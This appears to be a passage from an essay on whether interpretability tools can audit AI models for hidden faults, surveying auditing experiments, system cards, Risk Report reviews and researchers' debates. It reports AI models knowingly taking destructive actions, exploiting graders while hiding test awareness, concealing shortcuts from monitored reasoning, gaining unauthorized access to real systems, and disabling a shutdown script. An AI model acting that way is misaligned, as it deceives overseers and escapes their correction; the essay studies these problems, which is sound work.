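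If researchers have trained a model to keep a certain word secret, an auditor can read which concepts are active just before the model answers and pick out any that appear nowhere in the conversation. The secret word is likely to be among them. Similar strategies have also worked on the model from Marks and colleagues' game.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same kinds of tools help with behavior that nobody planted. They ran language models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and collected 30 answers to each. An AI investigator picked out unexpected behavior and edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find the cause.

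In one conversation, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a short program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, so the result of randomNum(10, 2) ranges from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 answers. When the investigator renamed the two inputs to a and b, the error appeared in only one of 30 answers, so the original names had evidently caused it.

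The researchers then turned such experiments into questions for a second AI system, the predictor. It read the conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated whether the edit would change the behavior. An edit counted as making a difference if it changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and as making no difference if it changed the rate by at most 15. The predictor either worked from the conversation alone or also used one of three tools for reading activations: sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

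None of the tools made the predictor more accurate. This held for two target models and three families of predictors, and a night of automated attempts to improve the prompts and settings did not change it. The tools influenced the predictor's answers, but they misled it about as much as they helped.

The tools' outputs explain part of this failure. They nearly always included both the suspected cause and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. For edits that changed the behavior, the natural language autoencoder's output described the cause as producing the behavior in only 0.6 percent of cases. Finding an out-of-place concept can be enough to identify a planted secret, but in the program "max" and "min" are in plain view, and the auditor needs to know what they do.

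Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations. A predictor that could change them would come close to running the experiment it was supposed to predict. The result therefore doesn't count against tracing circuits or intervening on features, which might reveal the missing connection. Some of the edits may also have been unpredictable by any method. Anyone who can run the model can try the edit, so the questions only stand in for harder ones, such as whether a model processed a prompt as a possible test without mentioning this in its output. Still, if a tool fails on questions with known answers, people have less reason to trust it where nobody can check.

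Defenders of these tools often recommend them as a source of hypotheses that an auditor can then test by other means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues presented natural language autoencoders this way. Karvonen and colleagues re-examined the four published case studies from that work, including the one about planning rhymes. In each, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behavior alone. Four examples are too few to settle the question, but they were among the few public cases in which a tool had suggested what was wrong.

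The study also weakens the contrast between testing and reading that Olah drew in 2021. By going through many answers and picking out what was strange, the investigator found thousands of behaviors that nobody had thought to test for, at a cost of about one or two dollars each. Automated testing can therefore find unknown problems too, if they show up on the prompts somebody runs. It would still miss a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the factors of RSA-2048.

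Success on planted faults is thus weak evidence that a method can find natural ones. Failure is somewhat stronger evidence that it can't, because most planted faults should be easier to find, unless a red team has worked hard to hide them. Results also depend heavily on how researchers plant the fault, as they did for the 56 models, and nobody knows which way of planting faults is closest to how they arise by accident.

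### Inspections of released models

Developers now use interpretability on models they are about to release, and publish some of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 include examples of its use on questions with no known answer, such as whether a model has noticed, without saying so, that it is being tested. Most of these examples come with warnings about how far to trust the tools.

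In the June 2026 card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. According to the company's interpretability analyses, the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The actions were visible in the model's behavior, so interpretability did not discover the fault, but it did help diagnose it. Clearer rules might correct a model that does not know an action is forbidden, but they would probably do less for one that already knows.

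Another finding in the card comes closer to a fault that nobody would have noticed without interpretability. According to a summary by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic looked at training episodes in coding environments where the risk of gaming the grader was high. In about 24 percent of them the model showed signs of knowing it was being graded, and in 6 percent it was actively exploiting this. The model almost never mentioned this awareness, and only interpretability tools revealed it. It seemed to affect how the model presented its work, for instance by making it hedge more, but not the code.

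Somebody who read only the model's answers would probably not have learned this. However, nobody can independently check the 24 percent, and such figures come from the kind of tools that did not help in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments. Anthropic still deployed Fable 5 after the finding.

The most serious faults that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 were discovered in another way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during security tests in which the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet.

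Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth, dating from January, among transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage had flagged. This turned up the same four cases and no others of similar severity. So the company found these faults by reviewing records of behavior after the event, in one case about seven months later.

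Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's wider case that its models are safe enough to use. One of its main claims is that the models are very unlikely to have severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what their developers want, that nobody has detected. The report gives four arguments. The first draws on experience with earlier models, the next two draw on what is known about training processes, and only the fourth rests on an assessment of the models themselves. Inspection of the models' internals would mostly belong to the fourth. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

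METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

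METR's review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change any conclusions before publication. A more thorough review might reach a different verdict. The reviewers' main reason for thinking the models safe becomes weaker with every more capable model, and it does not depend on anyone having understood a network.

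### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, describes a training run that mistakenly penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, the text that many language models produce before they answer. The run was an accidental test of something close to Olah and colleagues' 2018 warning about training on what a tool shows.

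The penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts, and it seemed to work, because the shortcuts that the model discussed openly in its written reasoning fell by 61 percent. But over the same period, the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have greatly underestimated the problem. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

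The result supports the warning only indirectly, because it concerns written reasoning rather than activations. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still do the same thing. Removing a concept from the activations may be harder, since the model might need it there to carry out the shortcut. But training could instead move the concept somewhere the tool does not examine, as in the example of the hiring model. Google's account does not establish which would happen, but it does show that a company can accidentally create the pressure described in the 2018 article, even while trying to avoid it.

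## Does this progress close the gap or show how wide it is?

People understand far more about neural networks than they did in 2017, but nobody can yet inspect a leading model and establish that it is safe. Some researchers conclude that the gap is closing and others that it is as wide as ever, partly because they measure different things.

### Three ways to measure the gap

The number of parts people understand in the strongest model can grow while the share they understand shrinks. In 2020 Olah estimated that the Clarity team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's 10,000 neurons, or 30 percent, quite well. By 2024 Anthropic had extracted more than 30 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and now runs Anthropic, estimated in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On these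 figures, the total grew ten-thousandfold while the share fell to about 3 percent.

The comparison is rough because features are different from neurons, and extracting a feature takes much less work than understanding it. The networks have also grown, from 6.8 million parameters in InceptionV1 to trillions in the largest open models. If researchers had kept working on InceptionV1 alone, the share would probably have risen.

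A third measure is whether people understand enough to make a particular safety decision, and this can improve even when they understand only a tiny share of the model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Anthropic's usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behavior unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it, after which the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time.

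Lindsey's team needed to understand only one direction to learn that the perfect score meant little. The 8 percent may not be the true rate, since the change only partly removed the awareness and could have disturbed the model in other ways. But it was enough to rule out the conclusion that the model never misbehaves. The team would have needed to understand far more of the model to establish that it was safe.

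### The case that the gap is closing

Amodei compared the aim to an MRI scan that would probably reveal whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and where its safeguards are weak. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability would get there within five to ten years. Anthropic had a nearer goal, for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The main argument was that recent progress had been fast, since a year earlier nobody could trace a language model's steps or identify millions of its concepts.

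Amodei also thought that the scan might come too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. One of his proposals was to restrict chip exports to China, so that democratic countries could spend a lead of a year or two on interpretability.

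In a footnote to the essay, Amodei recommended treating interpretability like a hidden exam. He said developers should be very hesitant to train a model directly on the results, and should not consult them too often in one training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the exam into the model. This restraint protects the tools' value as independent evidence, but it also limits how often developers can use them to fix problems.

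Twenty months later, Anthropic's interpretability team no longer focuses on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved toward research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading what a model writes, the alternative to looking inside it, is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

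This shows that the need for interpretability has grown even as the tools improved, though it doesn't show that Anthropic will miss its goal. In October 2026, METR was still not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The goal is also hard to check because nobody knows how many problems a model has, so nobody can tell when a method detects most of them.

The most optimistic argument of 2026 came from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that much of the field, including Cammarata, misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata and Olah had found the circuit in *Zoom In* that seems to spread a car feature over several dog neurons. It was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination. According to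 a summary of the argument in *Media Monitor* (2026), the neuron that responds to cats and cars is responding to a V shape they share.

On this view, most neurons that seem to have unrelated meanings have one original function from which the others developed. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its design but the same size and training data. Almost no neuron in the last layer of the original network was easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 percent in the new one.

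Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. The smaller ones had coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. These results count against Olah's theory that networks of middling strength use confused concepts because they lack capacity. They also suggest that part of the difficulty with InceptionV1 came from its design, much as OpenAI's sparse models suggested for language models.

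The figures for language models are more tentative. A neuron in Qwen3-32B can output positive or negative numbers, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, roughly 90 percent of the poles had one main function, about 7 percent had two related ones, and only 2 to 4 percent remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, even by the most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single function.

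Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) give the hypothesis some support in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They find that neurons are sparse, that people can describe them concisely, and that the descriptions predict when the neurons fire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights the finding that removing the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations in one type of model increased the loss by only 2.9 percent. testingthewaters also notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the methods work on those companies' unpublished designs.

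Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University had defended the field against its critics in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but he called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch and did not think it made the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' workings. *Media Monitor* reports both reactions from an article in MIT Technology Review.

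| Source of the figures | Network | What counts as understood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olah, 2020 | InceptionV1 | neurons that the team understood quite well | about 30% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Claude 3 Sonnet | features found, out of perhaps a billion | about 3% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | neuron poles whose jobs somebody can describe | about 96–98% |
| Hilton, 2026 | the top models | inner workings | less than 0.01% |

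Cammarata and Hilton could both be right. Somebody who can describe what nearly every neuron does has a good list of parts, but still has to find out how millions of them work together to produce a particular answer. If Cammarata's results hold for the leading models, researchers will have made great progress in finding the right units, but they will still need to show that their explanations are faithful to the whole network, cover its rare behaviors and hold up against deception.

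### The case that it will stay wide

Other critics doubt that even a perfect list of a model's features would make AI safe. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) attacked enumerative safety, a plan in which auditors list all of a model's features and look for dangerous ones. Segerie argued that features are not dangerous in themselves, since a model with a feature that responds to guns may simply be good at recognizing them. Segerie also argued that dangerous abilities consist of harmless parts. A model's awareness of its own situation, for example, includes knowing the date, its location and what its users need, and removing that knowledge would make the model less useful.

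Tracing circuits partly answers this objection, because the connections may show whether the gun feature leads to a warning or to a plan. Segerie thought the method only replaced a list of features with a list of circuits.

Segerie also considered auditing a model for deception out of reach, and quoted an argument from Hubinger that conflicts with Christiano's hope of finding the harmful part of a network already active during training. Hubinger argued, in effect, that the harmful plan need not exist yet. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, and may still take the chance when it comes. An inspector might not find a plan, but would find the general ability to reason, which is active all the time.

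Segerie proposed reading what models write instead. The post argued that the first AI systems with human-level abilities would probably have to write out their reasoning to carry out a complicated plan, and that text is much easier to monitor than activations. This was a good argument in 2023, and monitoring written reasoning has since become common. But the results from Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that the argument is getting weaker as models learn to do more reasoning without writing it down.

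About a year and a half after the original post, Segerie reviewed its claims and concluded that sparse autoencoders had worked surprisingly well, that "out of reach" was now a little too strong, and that the fear that interpretability research would itself be harmful had probably been wrong. But Segerie still could not name a technique based on tracing mechanisms that beat older methods at a practical task on a realistic model. Segerie also noted that if a model misbehaves only after a trigger, and researchers train an autoencoder on text without the trigger, the resulting dictionary of features will not contain the deception.

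Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, strongly disagreed with the original post. He thought that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that interpretability was the most promising route to a principled understanding of how deep learning works. This is a good reason to do the research, but an auditor cannot use it to predict when that understanding will arrive.

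Some people make the stronger claim that a network could hide deception so well that nobody could ever find it, much as system A hid its messages in MIRI's cat pictures. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* accepts that this is possible in principle, but argues that training finds only certain kinds of algorithms, which are unlikely to be as well hidden as an encrypted message. If so, the width of the gap depends on what training produces, which researchers can investigate.

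Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott gave a more general reason for pessimism in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They regarded neural networks as complex systems like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. They doubted that anyone could compress the behavior of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, into a paragraph about a billionth of that size. An explanation that short would leave out unusual cases, which are often where the risks are.

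This argument works well against short explanations, but Olah had expected an explanation as long as the Linux kernel. Nobody has to understand the whole kernel at once, because different people can check different parts. But programmers wrote the kernel so that others could divide up the work, and a network may not divide as neatly.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also argued from the field's record that its returns had been "roughly nonexistent". DeepMind researchers had spent months tracing a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, but the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In another case, researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the same neuron responded to different kinds of sentences in another dataset.

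They still wanted researchers to look inside models, but recommended studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead of neurons and circuits, and changing those patterns to control a model. The later audit of Sonnet 4.5 supports this recommendation, since Lindsey's team did much the same when it subtracted a direction. According to Nanda and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did no better at that task. The audit is therefore evidence that interpretability has some practical use, but it gives little reason to hope that researchers will be able to read a network like code.

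### Positions in between

Many researchers accept that the gap is wide but think partial understanding is still worth having. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved problems with the methods themselves, with applying them to particular goals, and with their place in society and policy. Its more than twenty authors included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, so the list comes close to a shared view of the field.

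Neel Nanda went further in May 2025. Nanda, in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, rejected a common argument that Nanda had once believed. The argument is that a deceptive AI can fake its words but not its thoughts, so only interpretability can provide a highly reliable safeguard. Nanda agreed that tests of behavior are unreliable, but thought people were applying a double standard, because interpretability has equally serious problems. An auditor who finds no sign of deception may simply have missed it. (Nanda first presented the post as a reply to Amodei, then added a correction, because Amodei had not explicitly claimed that interpretability was the only way.)

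Nanda therefore recommended a portfolio of imperfect methods. Suppose that tests of behavior miss 10 percent of deceptive models and an interpretability tool misses 40 percent. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both will miss only 4 percent of deceptive models (0.1 × 0.4). If the tool catches only models that the tests also catch, the figure stays at 10 percent. A weak tool can help a lot if it fails in different cases. But neither result is close to the 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe that Nanda suggested as a rough definition of high reliability.

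One reader of the post thought that understanding 99.9 percent of a model might be enough, because developers could then run only the part they understood. Another answered that existing explanations covered tiny parts of a model and accounted for at most something like 20 to 50 percent of those parts.

Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for the podcast of the careers organization 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of interpretability "probably dead". Nanda allowed for one large exception, which was that AI systems might come to do the equivalent of thousands of years of interpretability research, with results Nanda could not predict.

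Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, which had already given sparse autoencoders a lower priority, announced in December 2025 that it had turned from trying to fully reverse engineer networks to what it called pragmatic interpretability. The team felt that near-complete reverse engineering was still far out of reach, and the useful results so far had come from very incomplete understanding. It now measures its progress on "proxy tasks", experiments with a clear result that stand in for a real safety problem, and tries the simplest method first.

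In one task, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they made clear that shutdown did, it always complied. They never examined its activations, which would have been expensive for a model of that size.

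Some readers saw this change as a retreat. One doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and wrote that everyone seemed to have given up on solving the whole problem. Another reader replied that small improvements account for the vast majority of the world's progress. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* predicts that researchers will pursue scores on practical tasks at the expense of understanding, because they will keep any method that beats the simple ones, even if it explains nothing.

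Two leading teams have now set aside full reverse engineering for different reasons. DeepMind's researchers were disappointed with their results, while Lindsey mainly describes urgent new work, such as investigating why Claude models attacked real computer systems. Lindsey's reasons are weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible, but they suggest that fewer people at the largest companies are working towards it.

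### Olah's bridge

In 2019 Olah gave an analogy, reported by Hubinger (writing as evhub), that may explain why people draw opposite conclusions from the same progress. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realize what could go wrong with a bigger one. After seeing engineers analyze a bridge's structure, that person would find any bridge without such an analysis alarming. Olah expected people to react the same way to neural networks once it became normal to understand at least part of them.

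Researchers can now describe much of what is missing. *Concrete Problems* gave transparency one line in 2016, while Sharkey and colleagues later needed a long paper to list the open problems. Nobody in 2017 could have said what share of a layer's activations an explanation left out, or which London boroughs lacked a feature. Both readings are true in this sense, because people understand more in total and also see more clearly how much they do not understand.

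However, a more visible gap is not necessarily a wider one. If advances and failures both count as evidence of how much is missing, no result could refute the claim that the gap is widening. The claim that it is closing has a similar weakness if any new feature or circuit counts in its favor.

People could test both claims by choosing a measure in advance. For example, researchers could plant hidden faults in each year's strongest models and record how many the auditors find at a fixed rate of false alarms. If the success rate rose over several years, the gap would be closing for that kind of fault, whereas a fall despite better tools would mean it was widening. Nobody has run such a series, and the auditing games so far differ too much in their models, faults and rules to form one.

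Olah also expected engineers to become worried about what they did not know. METR's review of Anthropic fits this prediction, because the reviewers noticed what the company's evidence did not rule out. But Anthropic released Fable 5 even after its own tools had detected that a model often knew it was being graded without saying so. The analogy also leaves out that nobody yet knows how to analyze a large neural network the way engineers can analyze a bridge. A builder who skips the analysis of a bridge is negligent because engineers know how to do it.

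### Missing knowledge and unused tools

Some of the shortfall comes from developers not using tools they could use. Nanda and colleagues write that when a new safety problem appears, standard methods often work, but no one has properly tried them. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda praised linear probes as a simple, boring technique that actually works. Lindsey stresses the urgency of both deploying and improving tools that monitor a model's activations. Amodei urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability.

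Cost explains part of this. Segerie pointed out that Anthropic had used its large dictionaries on the medium-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, not on the larger Opus. A company that knows how to run a tool but doesn't because of the price is at least partly neglecting it. But Templeton and colleagues estimated that the full dictionary would take more computing power than training the model did. If they are right, a bigger budget is not a realistic answer, and researchers need a method that needs less computing power.

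The evidence that knowledge is missing comes from people who had the tools and used them. The auditors in the sandbagging game could examine activations but did no better than chance, and the tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments did not improve predictions. DeepMind's team had the budget and expertise for sparse autoencoders but turned away from them because of the results.

A large part of the shortfall in catching hidden faults comes from companies not using the tools they already have. If every company used today's probes and steering methods on every model, they would probably catch more cases like Sonnet 4.5's, where a good test score concealed a problem. But wider use would not let anyone rule out a hidden fault, because nobody knows how to tell a model without one from a model whose fault the tools have missed.

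Governments face the same difficulty. Amodei thought it made no sense yet to legally require companies to scan their models, because it was unclear what they should have to do. He proposed instead that companies be required to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. This would let outsiders see which existing tools each company leaves unused, though it would not supply the missing knowledge.
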